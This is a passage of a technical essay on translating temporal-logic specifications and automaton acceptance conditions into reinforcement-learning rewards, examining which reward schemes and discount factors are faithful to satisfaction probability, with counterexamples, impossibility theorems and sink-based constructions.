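| p | Policy trained on ρ₁ | Policy trained on ρ₂ | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.91 | 1 |
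| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 1 |

These numbers are satisfaction probabilities. At p = 0.5 the engineer trains and checks two policies, and finds that each fails a third of the time. The sizes of R₊ and R₋ don't matter, because the average reward under ρ₁, xR₊ − (1 − x)R₋, grows with x regardless.

The right pair can't be chosen in advance because the first move decides which pair the run can satisfy. Every run of the best policy satisfies one of the pairs, but the runs don't all satisfy the same one. Sadigh and colleagues overlook this difference in their proof, which relies on the unproved proposition that a policy succeeds with probability 1 exactly when a single pair is satisfied in every set of states where the policy can end up. Their two experiments couldn't have exposed the problem because each used an automaton with only one pair. In one, a robot in a five-by-five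 grid had to keep visiting two regions and avoid a third. The other involved two traffic signals.

Adding the two rewards together favours the best policy on this grid but can fail in other environments. Under the sum, reading g₁ is worth R₊ − R₋, because g₁ belongs to both G₁ and B₂, and reading g₂ is worth the same. Suppose another environment has a g₁ cell next to a g₂ cell, so that a robot can step back and forth between them forever. Doing so satisfies neither FG g₁ nor FG g₂, yet it earns exactly as much per step as resting in either cell.

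In their 2020 paper on reward schemes, Hahn and colleagues wrote that there was still no direct translation from Rabin automata to rewards. A general proof that no memoryless reward works for these automata came later. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Games with Linear Temporal Logic Objectives* (2020) translates them indirectly, by adding the index of a Rabin pair to the learner's state. This combines all the pairs in one learning problem, but the number of states grows linearly with the number of pairs. The jump in a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton has a similar effect. On the grid, it lets the policy move, see where it has landed, and only then commit to "g₁ forever" or "g₂ forever".

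### One point for every accepting transition

Büchi acceptance has no pairs to choose between and no penalty, only a reward for accepting transitions. Hasanbeig, Kantaros and colleagues (2019) defined such a reward in *Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Control Synthesis with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees*. Their limit-deterministic automaton has several accepting sets, and a successful run visits each of them infinitely often. A visit to a set earns a fixed reward r, but another visit to the same set earns nothing until the run has visited all the others, so the learner can't keep collecting reward from the easiest set. The discount factor γ is the same at every step.

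They claim that the policy with the highest return also has the highest satisfaction probability. With a single accepting set, however, the scheme reduces to a fixed reward for each accepting transition, and the four-cell robot is again a counterexample. In *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019) raised a similar objection to the first reward for limit-deterministic automata. They also repeated both objections to the Rabin scheme, citing Hahn and colleagues. Their own scheme does not use a constant discount.

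Hasanbeig and colleagues state in their proof that the discounted return is a constant multiple of the probability of reaching an accepting end component. The multiple would have to be the same for every policy, but the return divided by the satisfaction probability is 1/(1 − γ²) for the shuttling robot and 1/(1 − γ) for the gambler. The gambler's ratio is almost twice the robot's when γ is close to 1.

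They knew of the counterexample and answered it in an appendix. In their version, going right fails with probability ν and otherwise earns r at every step, while going left earns r at every third step for certain. Left has the higher discounted return if

γ²/(1 + γ + γ²) > 1 − ν.

The left-hand side stays below 1/3 for every γ below 1. So if going right succeeds at least a third of the time, no discount factor below 1 gives the correct answer. Hasanbeig and colleagues concede that this can happen for some ν, but reply that their algorithm learns in episodes and therefore permits γ = 1.

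At γ = 1 both returns are infinite, so they compare the two actions after n rewards each. By then, left has earned nr and right has earned (1 − ν)nr on average, which favours left. But n rewards take n steps on the right and 3n on the left. Over 300 steps with ν = 0.1, right earns 270r on average and left earns 100r. Comparing over equal steps is fairer because an episode in their algorithm ends after a fixed number of steps unless the automaton gets stuck first. The usual convergence guarantee for Q-learning also requires γ below 1. The reply therefore doesn't refute the counterexample.

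Rewarding each visit has one advantage that a faithful reward need not have. Hasanbeig and colleagues also trained a robot whose controller replaces the chosen action with a random one a fifth of the time. The robot always risks hitting an obstacle as it travels between the places it has to visit, so the satisfaction probability is 0 under every policy. All policies are therefore equally good by the specification, and a faithful reward may rank any of them highest. A reward per visit still favours the policy that visits more of the accepting sets before the robot hits an obstacle, which Hasanbeig and colleagues call the policy closest to satisfaction.

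### How often, or whether forever

Hahn and colleagues call the constant discount "not technically correct" but say it "usually works and provides good results in practice". The average reward helps explain both why it is incorrect and why it usually works.

Let P(C) be the probability that a run of a stationary policy settles in the set C of product states, and f(C) the long-run fraction of steps there that are accepting transitions. With a reward of 1 per accepting transition, the average reward is

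J = Σ P(C) · f(C),

while the satisfaction probability is

Sat = Σ P(C), taken over those C with f(C) > 0.

The reward depends on how often accepting transitions occur, but satisfaction requires only that they recur forever, so any positive f(C) should count as 1. For the robot, f is 1/2 in the shuttling loop and 1 in cell 2, a difference large enough to outweigh a 10% risk of failure. The Rabin reward ρ₁ on the grid has a cruder version of the same flaw. Resting in the g₂ cell should count as 1 but counts as a loss, because ρ₁ is based on visits to g₁ rather than on whether the run settles on either label.

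If f(C) is the same in all the accepting sets, J is a fixed multiple of Sat and the reward ranks stationary policies correctly. This is often true, or nearly true, in small test environments where every way of succeeding takes a similar number of steps. Risks that the policy takes repeatedly are also harmless, at least under the average reward, because a loop that breaks with some fixed probability on each round eventually breaks and contributes 0 to both J and Sat. Problems come from risks that the policy takes once and does not face again.

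One can also bound the damage. Suppose f(C) lies between f_min and f_max in every accepting set that matters. Let π be a stationary policy with the highest average reward and π* one with the highest satisfaction probability. Then

f_max · Sat(π) ≥ J(π) ≥ J(π*) ≥ f_min · Sat(π*),

so π achieves at least the fraction f_min/f_max of the best satisfaction probability. For the four-cell robot this guarantees one half, and a gamble with p just above 1/2 comes as close to that as one likes. If the slowest safe loop takes a hundred steps and the fastest risky one takes a single step, the guarantee is only 1%.

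Discounting introduces another error. Transient accepting transitions also add to the return, so when γ is low, a few early ones can outweigh an endless series that starts later. This error does disappear as γ approaches 1.

This may be why authors kept relying on a large γ. In *Reinforcement Learning of Control Policy for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, Oura, Sakakibara and Ushio (2020) reward the learner for visiting an accepting set that it hasn't visited for some number of steps, and they report that the method can learn an optimal policy when the discount factor is close enough to 1. A large γ fixes the problem of transient accepting transitions but not that of unequal frequencies, since the four-cell robot at p = 0.9 keeps gambling however close to 1 the engineer sets γ.

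## Why some translations cannot be faithful

Two theorems limit what any translation rule can do, even one that avoids the mistakes of rewards copied from the acceptance condition. Alur and colleagues prove that no discounted reward is faithful in every environment, even for a specification as simple as "eventually reach g". *An Impossibility Result in Automata-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2022) proves that Rabin automata can't in general be turned into rewards without extra memory. Both proofs rely on premises that a translation can give up, and the translations that work give up at least one.

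### A certain route that takes too long

A robot has to reach a cell labeled g. From the start it can *gamble*, which takes it straight to g with probability p and otherwise into a dead end. Or it can *queue*, which takes it to a waiting cell. At each step there, it moves to g with probability q and otherwise stays. If q is above 0, queueing reaches g with probability 1, after an average wait of 1/q steps.

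Suppose the learner gets a reward of 1 when it first reaches g and nothing otherwise. Gambling then has a discounted return of p, and queueing has a return of

γq / (1 − γ(1 − q)).

With p = 0.9, q = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, queueing is worth only about 0.09. The learner gambles and fails one time in ten, although it could have been certain to succeed. Queueing has the higher return only if

γ > p / (p + (1 − p)q),

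which is about 0.99989 here.

| γ | q | Return of queueing | Return of gambling | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.9 | no |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.9 | no |
| 0.9999 | 0.001 | 0.91 | 0.9 | yes |
| 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.50 | 0.9 | no |
| 0.99999 | 0.0001 | 0.91 | 0.9 | yes |

Any fixed γ fails if the queue is slow enough or the gamble's p is close enough to 1. For example, at γ = 0.9999 and q = 0.001, the learner prefers any gamble with p between 0.91 and 1 to the queue.

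### Paying the robot to wait

An engineer could try to offset the delay by adding a small reward for each step in the waiting cell. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 0.009 per step raises the return of queueing from 0.09 to just over 0.9, so the learner now queues. But suppose the queue never moves (q = 0) and the gamble succeeds half the time. Queueing forever then returns 0.89 and gambling returns 0.5, so the learner chooses to queue and never reaches g.

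The reward would have to be high for a slow queue and low for an endless one, but the two can look the same over any finite number of steps. Alur and colleagues use this to rule out every discounted reward. Their environment has the same four states as the example (start, g, waiting cell and dead end), and they scale all rewards between 0 and 1.

In the first case, p = 1 and q = 0. Gambling always reaches g and queueing never does, so a faithful reward must give gambling a higher return, by some gap ε > 0.

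Rewards after step t add at most γᵗ/(1 − γ) to the return, which is less than ε/2 when t is large. With γ = 0.99 and a gap of ε = 1, t = 528 is enough.

Now let q be slightly above 0, but small enough that the robot is almost certainly still waiting at step t. The return of queueing then rises by at most slightly more than ε/2, so it stays below the return of gambling. We can then lower p slightly below 1 and still keep the return of gambling higher. Queueing now reaches g with probability 1 and gambling only with probability p, so the reward ranks the wrong policy first.

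The translation can't account for these changes because they affect only the transition probabilities, which it doesn't receive. Extra memory doesn't help, since the proof already allows each reward to depend on the whole history of the run. Alur and colleagues add that a small modification of the proof covers "never reach b".

### Ways around the discounting theorem

The argument also assumes that rewards are bounded. If the robot received a reward of γ⁻ᵗ for first reaching g when the discount is γᵗ, the reward would cancel the discount, and the expected return would equal the satisfaction probability exactly. But at γ = 0.99, the reward after 1,000 steps would be about 23,000. A finite reward machine can't produce rewards that grow without limit, and the convergence guarantee for Q-learning requires bounded rewards.

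Partial knowledge of the environment is more practical, as it was for ζ. If the engineer knows that p is at most 0.9 and q is at least 0.001, γ = 0.9999 is faithful for every environment in that range.

The discount factor can also rise during training. In *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, Le and colleagues maximise an average reward by solving a series of discounted problems with ever smaller errors, setting γ = 1 − 1/k in round k. In the queue example, γ would then pass the threshold after round 9,001, but the learner would have no way to detect this.

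The theorem keeps the environment fixed, so it also doesn't cover translations that change the environment, for instance by ending some runs early. The known translations of this kind into discounted reward still have a parameter whose safe values depend on P. Alur and colleagues also prove that such changes can't make a translation into discounted reward robust, even for a specification of the form "always stay safe". They assume that some policy attains the highest return and that each step in the changed environment uses at most one step in the original.

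Suppose that resting is always safe and jumping is always fatal. Then the probabilities change by a tiny δ, so that each step of rest fails with probability δ and a jump leads to permanent safety with probability δ. Resting forever now fails with probability 1, so the best policy is to jump.

Discounted returns hardly change when δ is small, so a policy with the highest return in the altered environment has almost the highest return in the original one. A robust translation is faithful, so this policy must jump in the altered environment. Robustness would also make it nearly the best policy for satisfying the specification in the original environment, which is impossible because jumping always fails there. Alur and colleagues leave open whether a translation could avoid this contradiction by taking an unlimited number of real steps for each simulated one.

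One can also change the specification. In *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017) argued early on that rewards are a poor way to specify behaviour independently of the environment. In their variant of LTL, temporal operators expire with a constant probability at each step, so "eventually g" means roughly "reach g before a random deadline". If the deadline has a 1% chance of arriving at each step, queueing succeeds about 9% of the time and gambling about 90%, so gambling is the right choice. This makes the task learnable, but an engineer who wanted g however long it took has given up her original specification.

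### Only a's or only b's

Rabin automata have a separate problem, unrelated to delay. Suppose every cell has exactly one of the labels a and b, and neither label is a hazard. The specification is (FG a) or (FG b), which means that from some moment on, the robot sees only a's or only b's. A Rabin automaton with a single state and two pairs can express this. In one pair, reading a is good and reading b is bad, and in the other it's the reverse.

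In a *memoryless* translation, the reward for a step can depend only on the automaton's transition (its states before and after the step and the label it reads) and on parameters that the engineer can set differently for each environment. With a one-state automaton, this leaves only two numbers to choose, the rewards for reading a and for reading b.

Suppose the robot can choose which label, a or b, it sees next. Always choosing a and always choosing b both satisfy the specification with probability 1. A reward that makes both policies optimal must give a and b the same value, so every run earns the same reward. A robot that tosses a fair coin at every step therefore also earns the maximum, but it fails the specification with probability 1 because it keeps seeing both labels.

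Hahn and colleagues generalise this argument to what they call convex objectives. An objective is convex if mixing optimal positional policies always gives another optimal policy. To mix two policies, the robot chooses at random between their actions at every step. Choosing one policy at random at the start would be harmless here, because the robot would then stick to one label. Discounted reward is convex because two optimal policies both choose, in every state, an action that leads to the highest possible return, so choosing randomly between those actions can't lower the return.

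The argument also assumes that "always a" and "always b" are both optimal for the reward. This follows from Hahn and colleagues' definition of a memoryless translation, which compares every pair of policies, but faithfulness doesn't require both to be optimal. A reward of 1 for a and 0 for b makes "always a" the only optimal policy in this environment, and that policy succeeds.

A slightly larger environment rules out this reward too. Suppose the robot starts in one of two rooms, chosen at random. In each room it can alternate between a and b cells forever or stay forever on one cell, labeled a in the first room and b in the second. Staying put succeeds with probability 1 in both rooms. But if a has a higher reward than b, the robot gets more reward by alternating in the second room, where it should stay on b. If b has a higher reward, the robot alternates in the first room instead. If the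 rewards are equal, alternating is also optimal in both rooms. So under discounted or average reward, no memoryless reward on the one-state automaton is faithful here, whatever its parameter values.

### Which acceptance conditions pass

The recurring set of an automaton's run is the set of transitions the run takes infinitely often. Hahn and colleagues' condition is that both the accepting and the rejecting recurring sets must be *closed under union*. If several sets are accepting and some run can have their union as its recurring set, then the union must be accepting too, and likewise for rejecting sets. The one-state automaton violates this, since {a} and {b} are accepting but {a, b} is rejecting.

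Four of the acceptance types in the table are new here. Co-Büchi acceptance requires certain transitions to occur only finitely often. Generalised Büchi acceptance requires a transition from each of several sets to recur forever, and generalised co-Büchi acceptance requires the transitions in at least one of several sets to stop recurring. Streett acceptance, the opposite of Rabin acceptance, requires that for every pair, either the bad transitions stop or the good ones recur forever.

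| Acceptance | Accepting sets closed under union? | Rejecting sets closed under union? | Memoryless translation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Büchi | yes | yes | yes |
| Co-Büchi | yes | yes | yes |
| Parity | yes | yes | yes |
| Rabin | not always | yes | not in general |
| Streett | yes | not always | not in general |
| Generalised Büchi | yes | not always | not in general |
| Generalised co-Büchi | not always | yes | not in general |

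Parity passes because the largest colour in a union is also the largest colour in one of the sets that form it. If all the sets are accepting, that colour is good, so the union is also accepting. The same holds for rejecting sets.

A simple example shows the failure for Streett automata. Suppose the specification is "infinitely many a's and infinitely many b's", and the robot can again choose its next label freely. With a one-state automaton and a one-cell environment, a positional policy always makes the same choice, so it produces only one label and violates the specification. But discounted and average rewards always have an optimal positional policy, so some reward-maximising policy violates the specification whatever the rewards are.

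Hahn and colleagues also base their intuition for Rabin automata on this. The Streett specification is the negation of the Rabin specification "only a's or only b's". If a reward ranked policies correctly for the Rabin specification, reversing its sign would rank them correctly for the Streett one. A learner could then find an optimal positional policy for the Streett specification, but no such policy exists.

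Closure under union is only a necessary condition, so the positive entries in the table rest on constructions, which Hahn and colleagues cite for parity automata and for Büchi automata that are good for MDPs. The negative entries apply to types of automata as a whole, and individual automata of those types can still satisfy the condition. A Rabin automaton with a single pair always does, because if two sets each avoid the bad transitions and include a good one, so does their union. This theorem therefore doesn't explain why the reward of Sadigh and colleagues fails on the four-cell robot, whose automaton needs only one pair. A better reward on the same automaton can handle that robot.

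### One more automaton state

A second automaton state is enough for "only a's or only b's". If the automaton remembers the last label, the reward can depend on whether the label has changed. The specification becomes "change labels only finitely often", which is a co-Büchi condition. In the environment with two rooms, a reward of 1 for repeating a label and 0 for changing it is already enough to make the robot stay put. (In other environments that simple reward would have the frequency problem of the earlier schemes, so a general translation needs more care.)

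This example also shows that whether the theorem's closure condition holds can depend on whether closure is defined over states or transitions. Hahn and colleagues define it over the automaton states that recur. The two-state automaton fails this definition because a run may stay in either state forever but may not keep moving between them. However, their rewards can depend on transitions, and a reward for repeating a label does separate these cases. Closure does hold for transitions, because no run can repeat both labels infinitely often without also changing between them infinitely often.

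The example contradicts their claim that average reward is also convex. "Always a" and "always b" both earn an average of 1 for repeating labels, while the robot that tosses a coin at every step earns only ½. This doesn't affect the result for the one-state automaton, because the argument with two rooms doesn't use convexity.

Hahn and colleagues note that the memory needed to convert a Rabin automaton to a parity automaton can multiply the number of states by a factorial. Converting it to a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton adds far fewer states, but the learner then has to choose when to jump.

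The two theorems therefore call for different remedies. An environment-dependent parameter helps with discounting, where memory doesn't, but only memory helps with Rabin automata. The same is true of the petrol task, since Le and colleagues prove that no average reward without memory is faithful for it, even if the engineer knows every transition probability.

### When the task is a list of policies

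In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) study which tasks a reward can express if it depends only on the current transition. They define a task without temporal logic, as a set of acceptable deterministic policies, an ordering of policies, or an ordering of trajectories of a fixed length. They prove that each kind includes some tasks that no such reward can express.

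Their main example has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are the two that use a different action in each state. Suppose the robot alternates between the two states whatever it does. Let x₁ and x₂ be the total discounted rewards for using action 1 or 2 in the first state, and y₁ and y₂ the same for the second state. The acceptable policies earn x₁ + y₂ and x₂ + y₁, and the unacceptable ones earn x₁ + y₁ and x₂ + y₂. Both pairs have the same sum, so the two acceptable policies can't both earn more than the two unacceptable ones. In a more familiar version, a robot on a grid must always move in the same direction but may choose which direction.

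This resembles the argument about a's and b's, with policies recombined state by state instead of by coin toss. But Abel and colleagues require more than faithfulness: every acceptable policy must get more reward than every unacceptable one. A reward is faithful as long as no unacceptable policy is optimal. Rewarding action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second is therefore faithful, since the only optimal policy is then an acceptable one. So their theorem doesn't imply either of the other two.

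They also prove that no choice of γ solves the problem in the two-state example. In the queue, by contrast, each environment has a γ that works, but no single γ works for all of them. Another of their theorems, closer to the queue, shows that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even though no single reward suits them all. Abel and colleagues conclude that the designer must know exactly which environment the learner will face.

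If the designer knows the environment's transition probabilities, a linear program can find a suitable reward or show that none exists. The program uses each policy's discounted visit counts to search for a reward that ranks the acceptable policies above the rest. It can also search for one reward that works in several known environments. A reward translation can't use this method because it doesn't have the transition probabilities.

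Abel and colleagues ran the program on random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the share of sets that had a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. So the failures aren't limited to contrived examples. It's harder to say how often they would affect an engineer, who is unlikely to want a random set of policies.

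Their other example has two policies, only one of them acceptable, that differ only in a state the robot never reaches. No reward can distinguish these policies, but they also have the same satisfaction probability under any specification, so the problem can't arise when translating a specification into a reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) compares policies by the outcomes they produce, so it also gives no reason to prefer one of the two.

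The grid task has a counterpart in temporal logic, and adding memory again solves the problem. An automaton that records the robot's first move can detect any change of direction, and the reward can then depend on whether the direction changed. Another option is to use several reward signals at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that, for any set of deterministic policies, some combination of signals can single out that set, but a standard learner maximises only one signal.

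## Faithful translations that stop or discount at accepting transitions

One way around the theorem on discounted rewards is to change the environment by ending some runs early. Hahn and colleagues did this in the paper that introduced the four-cell robot, and later described the result as the first faithful translation of omega-regular specifications for model-free learning.

Some translations give each accepting transition a small chance of ending the run, and reward the learner only when the run ends this way. A run that keeps taking accepting transitions is then certain to get the reward eventually, and it doesn't matter how long that takes.

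### Building the sink

The construction starts from the product of the environment and a Büchi automaton that is good for MDPs. It adds a sink state with no way out and a parameter ζ between 0 and 1. Each accepting transition leads to the sink with probability 1 − ζ and to its usual next state with probability ζ. Entering the sink earns a reward of 1, and every other step earns 0. Rewards are not discounted yet, so a policy's expected reward J(π) is its probability of reaching the sink.

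In the robot's product, shuttling from cell 0 leads to cell 3 with probability ζ and to the sink with probability 1 − ζ. Gambling leads to *trap* with probability 1 − p as before, to cell 2 with probability pζ, and to the sink with probability p(1 − ζ).

The software can simulate this without access to p. After each accepting transition in the real environment, with probability 1 − ζ, it gives the learner a reward of 1 and resets the environment.

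The shuttling robot reaches the sink with probability 1, and the gambler reaches it with probability p. At p = 0.9 the rewards are 1 and 0.9 for every ζ, so the learner prefers to shuttle. Once in cell 2, the gambler takes accepting transitions twice as often, but this only gets it to the sink sooner.

### Why the reward is close to the satisfaction probability

For this robot, the two policies' rewards equal their satisfaction probabilities. In general, a policy's reward can be higher than its satisfaction probability, and the proof bounds the difference.

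Suppose the software tosses its coins but lets the run continue whatever they say. Let N be the number of accepting transitions in the whole run, which may be infinite. The probability that no coin says stop is ζᴺ, or 0 if N is infinite. A policy's reward is therefore

J(π) = 1 − E[ζᴺ],

where E is the average over the policy's runs. Successful runs have infinite N, so each contributes 1 to the reward. A failing run contributes 1 − ζᴺ, which gives

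J(π) = Sat(π) + E[(1 − ζᴺ) · fail],

where "fail" is 1 if the run fails and 0 otherwise.

The reward is never below the satisfaction probability. It equals 1 only if the policy satisfies the specification with probability 1, because 1 − ζᴺ is below 1 for every failing run. So if such a policy exists, every ζ between 0 and 1 makes the scheme faithful.

When success isn't certain, we need to know how much the failing runs can add. The chance that at least one of N coins says stop is at most the sum of their separate chances, so 1 − ζᴺ ≤ N(1 − ζ). Let f(π) be the expected number of transient accepting transitions under π. Then

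J(π) − Sat(π) ≤ (1 − ζ) · f(π).

For a positional policy in a finite environment, f(π) is finite because the run settles into an end component after a finite number of steps on average. Raising ζ towards 1 therefore makes the difference as small as we like.

Now let g be the gap in satisfaction probability between the best policy π* and the best of the policies that fall short of it, and let f_max be the largest f(π) among positional policies. Suppose (1 − ζ) · f_max < g. Then for any positional policy π that isn't among the best,

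J(π) ≤ Sat(π) + (1 − ζ) · f_max < Sat(π) + g ≤ Sat(π*) ≤ J(π*).

So π earns less than π* and can't have the highest reward. Hahn and colleagues compare only positional policies. This is enough to find a threshold because there are finitely many of them, and they always include one that maximizes reward and one that maximizes satisfaction probability. If all policies have the same satisfaction probability, there is no gap, but then any policy the learner chooses is optimal.

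### Twenty accepting transitions and then failure

This example isn't from the paper. Suppose a learner has only two policies. *Sprint* takes 20 accepting transitions and then always fails. *Chance* succeeds with probability 0.5 and otherwise fails before taking any accepting transition. Sprint's reward is 1 − ζ²⁰, and Chance's is 0.5 for every ζ.

| ζ | Reward of Sprint | Bound from the proof, 20(1 − ζ) | Reward of Chance | Faithful? |
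|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.88 | 2 | 0.5 | no |
| 0.975 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes |
| 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.2 | 0.5 | yes |
| 0.9999 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.5 | yes |

The two rewards are equal when ζ²⁰ = 0.5, or ζ is about 0.966, and above that the learner chooses correctly. The proof requires 20(1 − ζ) < 0.5, so it guarantees the right choice only for ζ above 0.975. This condition is slightly stricter than necessary because the proof adds up the chances of stopping at each of the 20 transitions, although a run can stop only once.

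The same inequalities limit the damage when ζ is below the threshold, though Hahn and colleagues don't draw this conclusion. If π has the highest reward, then

Sat(π) ≥ J(π) − (1 − ζ) · f(π) ≥ J(π*) − (1 − ζ) · f(π) ≥ Sat(π*) − (1 − ζ) · f(π).

The learner therefore loses at most (1 − ζ) · f(π) in satisfaction probability. With at most 20 transient accepting transitions and ζ = 0.99, it loses at most 0.2, however small the gap g is. A tiny gap pushes the threshold very close to 1, but the learner then loses very little by choosing the worse policy.

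If we replace Chance with a policy that always succeeds, every ζ is faithful in theory. But at ζ = 0.5, Sprint earns 0.999999 and the successful policy earns 1, a difference that is hard to detect from samples. Hahn and colleagues saw this in the *deferred* test environment, where Q-learning gave the same value to a successful route and a chain of accepting transitions that was bound to fail, until ζ was high enough.

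### A reward at every accepting transition

In the sink scheme, the learner gets no reward until the run ends. Hahn and colleagues' 2020 paper on reward schemes includes a version that keeps the coin tosses but gives a reward of 1 for every accepting transition, whether or not the run ends there.

To compare it with the sink scheme, let T(π) be the expected total of these rewards, which is also the expected number of accepting transitions before the run ends. Each of them ends the run with probability 1 − ζ, and a run can end this way only once. The probability of ending is therefore (1 − ζ) times the expected number of accepting transitions:

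J(π) = (1 − ζ) · T(π).

So T(π) is J(π) divided by 1 − ζ. This divisor is the same for every policy, so the two versions rank policies identically and have the same threshold for ζ. At ζ = 0.99, the expected total is 100 for a policy that always succeeds, 50 for Chance and about 18 for Sprint.

This looks like the simple reward of 1 per accepting transition that fails on the four-cell robot, but the run now ends after an average of 100 accepting transitions, not after some number of steps. At p = 0.9 and ζ = 0.99, always shuttling earns 100 and gambling earns 90. With the simple reward and γ = 0.99, shuttling earned 50.3 and gambling earned 90.

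The other version removes the sink and the coins. It gives a reward of 1 for the first accepting transition, ζ for the second, ζ² for the third, and so on. These are the probabilities that a run in the total-reward version would get as far as each transition. A run with N accepting transitions earns

1 + ζ + … + ζᴺ⁻¹ = (1 − ζᴺ)/(1 − ζ),

or 1/(1 − ζ) if N is infinite. Averaging over runs gives exactly T(π).

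The learner can use this version without counting accepting transitions. It multiplies the value of everything after an accepting transition by ζ and leaves the value unchanged after any other step. This discounts by accepting transitions rather than by time, so it requires a learning algorithm whose discount factor can vary from step to step.

| Version | What happens at an accepting transition | Return of a run with N accepting transitions |
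|---|---|---|
| Sink | The run ends with probability 1 − ζ and earns 1 if it does | 1 with probability 1 − ζᴺ, otherwise 0 |
| Total reward | The run earns 1 and ends with probability 1 − ζ | (1 − ζᴺ)/(1 − ζ) on average |
| Acceptance discounting | The run earns 1 and later rewards shrink by a factor of ζ | (1 − ζᴺ)/(1 − ζ) exactly |

(In the versions that can end a run, N is the number of accepting transitions it would take if nothing ended it.)

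The versions differ in how much the return varies between runs, which matters for learning. Take a policy that always succeeds, with ζ = 0.99. Its return is always 1 in the sink version and always 100 under acceptance discounting. In the total-reward version, each accepting transition gives a reward of 1 and ends the run with probability 0.01, so the return follows a geometric distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation about 99.5.

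Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023) later used acceptance discounting under the name eventual discounting, in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*. *DeepLTL* (2024) illustrates it with an example in which action a always leads to a cycle with an accepting state, while action b leads to such a cycle with probability 0.99 and to a dead end otherwise. Ordinary discounting favours b in this example, while discounting only the visits to accepting states favours a. *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay* (2024) describes the resulting policies as "approximately probability-optimal" if the discount factor is chosen properly. The bound (1 − ζ) · f(π) supports this kind of claim without any knowledge of the gap.

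The factor can differ between accepting transitions. *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees* (2023) analyses returns in which the n-th visit to an accepting state gives a reward of Rₙ and multiplies later rewards by 1 − Rₙ. Ignoring the ordinary discount, the return is 1 minus the product of all the factors 1 − Rₙ, which is the probability of reaching the sink if the n-th visit leads there with probability Rₙ. The optimality proof requires every Rₙ to be below a sufficiently small bound and γ to be sufficiently close to 1.

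### Two discount factors

None of the three versions discounts ordinary steps, but the convergence guarantee for Q-learning requires their discount factor, γ, to be below 1. Bozkurt and colleagues discount at every state. An accepting state gives a reward of 1 − γ_B and multiplies later rewards by γ_B. Any other state gives no reward and multiplies later rewards by γ, which is larger than γ_B. The return always lies between 0 and 1. If γ were 1, it would be 1 − γ_Bᴺ, where N is the number of visits to accepting states.

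To see why γ has to be larger, take a loop that visits an accepting state once every k steps. Its value v, measured from the accepting state, satisfies

v = 1 − γ_B + γ_B · γᵏ⁻¹ · v,

so v = (1 − γ_B)/(1 − γ_B · γᵏ⁻¹). This loop always succeeds, so v should be 1. The table, which isn't from their paper, gives v for γ_B = 0.99.

| Steps per visit, k | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.9999 | γ = 0.99999 |
|---|---|---|---|
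| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.91 |

When the two factors are equal, v is close to 1/k, so the slow loop has a low value even though it always succeeds. A fixed reward per accepting transition causes the same error. Raising both factors together doesn't help, because v tends to 1/k as they approach 1.

Bozkurt and colleagues therefore make γ_B a function of γ and require (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) to tend to 0 as γ approaches 1. One choice is 1 − γ_B = √(1 − γ), which gives γ_B = 0.99 when γ = 0.9999. They prove that each policy's value then tends to its satisfaction probability. The proof works only if γ_B also approaches 1, which their stated condition doesn't ensure. With γ_B fixed at 0.5, the ratio still tends to 0, but Sprint's value tends to 1 − 0.5²⁰ even though Sprint never succeeds.

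The limit again implies a threshold for γ. Let d be the smallest positive difference in satisfaction probability between two policies. Once γ is close enough to 1 that every policy's value is within d/2 of its satisfaction probability, the policy with the highest value is also the most likely to satisfy the specification. As with ζ, the threshold depends on the unknown transition probabilities.

Hahn and colleagues show that this scheme combines acceptance discounting with the learning algorithm's ordinary discount. The learner applies both ζ and γ at an accepting transition, so γ_B = ζγ, and only γ at any other transition. Giving a reward of 1 − γ_B instead of 1 just rescales the returns. On this account, the reward is faithful because of ζ, and γ is included to help the learning algorithm.

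Alur and colleagues give a general way to replace discount factors that vary between states with a single factor and a sink. They use the largest factor, γ_max, everywhere. To make up the difference, they send the run from each state s to a new zero-reward sink state with probability 1 − γ(s)/γ_max. For the two discount factors here, γ_max is γ, so a run stops at an accepting state with probability 1 − γ_B/γ = 1 − ζ, exactly as in the scheme of Hahn and colleagues. The rewards at accepting states grow by a factor of 1/ζ to compensate for the runs that stop before receiving them. An ordinary learner with one discount factor can then be used.

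For any fixed ζ, a γ below 1 gives the right policy if it is close enough to 1. Hahn and colleagues rely on a standard result about Markov decision processes. When every policy's expected total reward is finite, as it is in their schemes, a policy that is optimal for all γ close enough to 1 also has the highest expected total reward.

They also cite a bound on how close is sufficient. If the environment has n states and its transition probabilities are fractions with numerators and denominators of at most M, then it is enough for 1 − γ to be smaller than

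1/((n!)² · 2²ⁿ⁺³ · M²ⁿ˙ⁿ),

where the last exponent is 2n². For four states and probabilities in tenths, this works out at about 10⁻³⁸. The bound covers the worst case, and Hahn and colleagues used γ = 0.99999 in their experiments.

### Why γ can't simply be 1

Setting γ = 1 would give every successful loop in the table a value of exactly 1. Several later papers allow this, including Voloshin and colleagues'. Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues (2024) use a three-state example in *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* to show what can go wrong.

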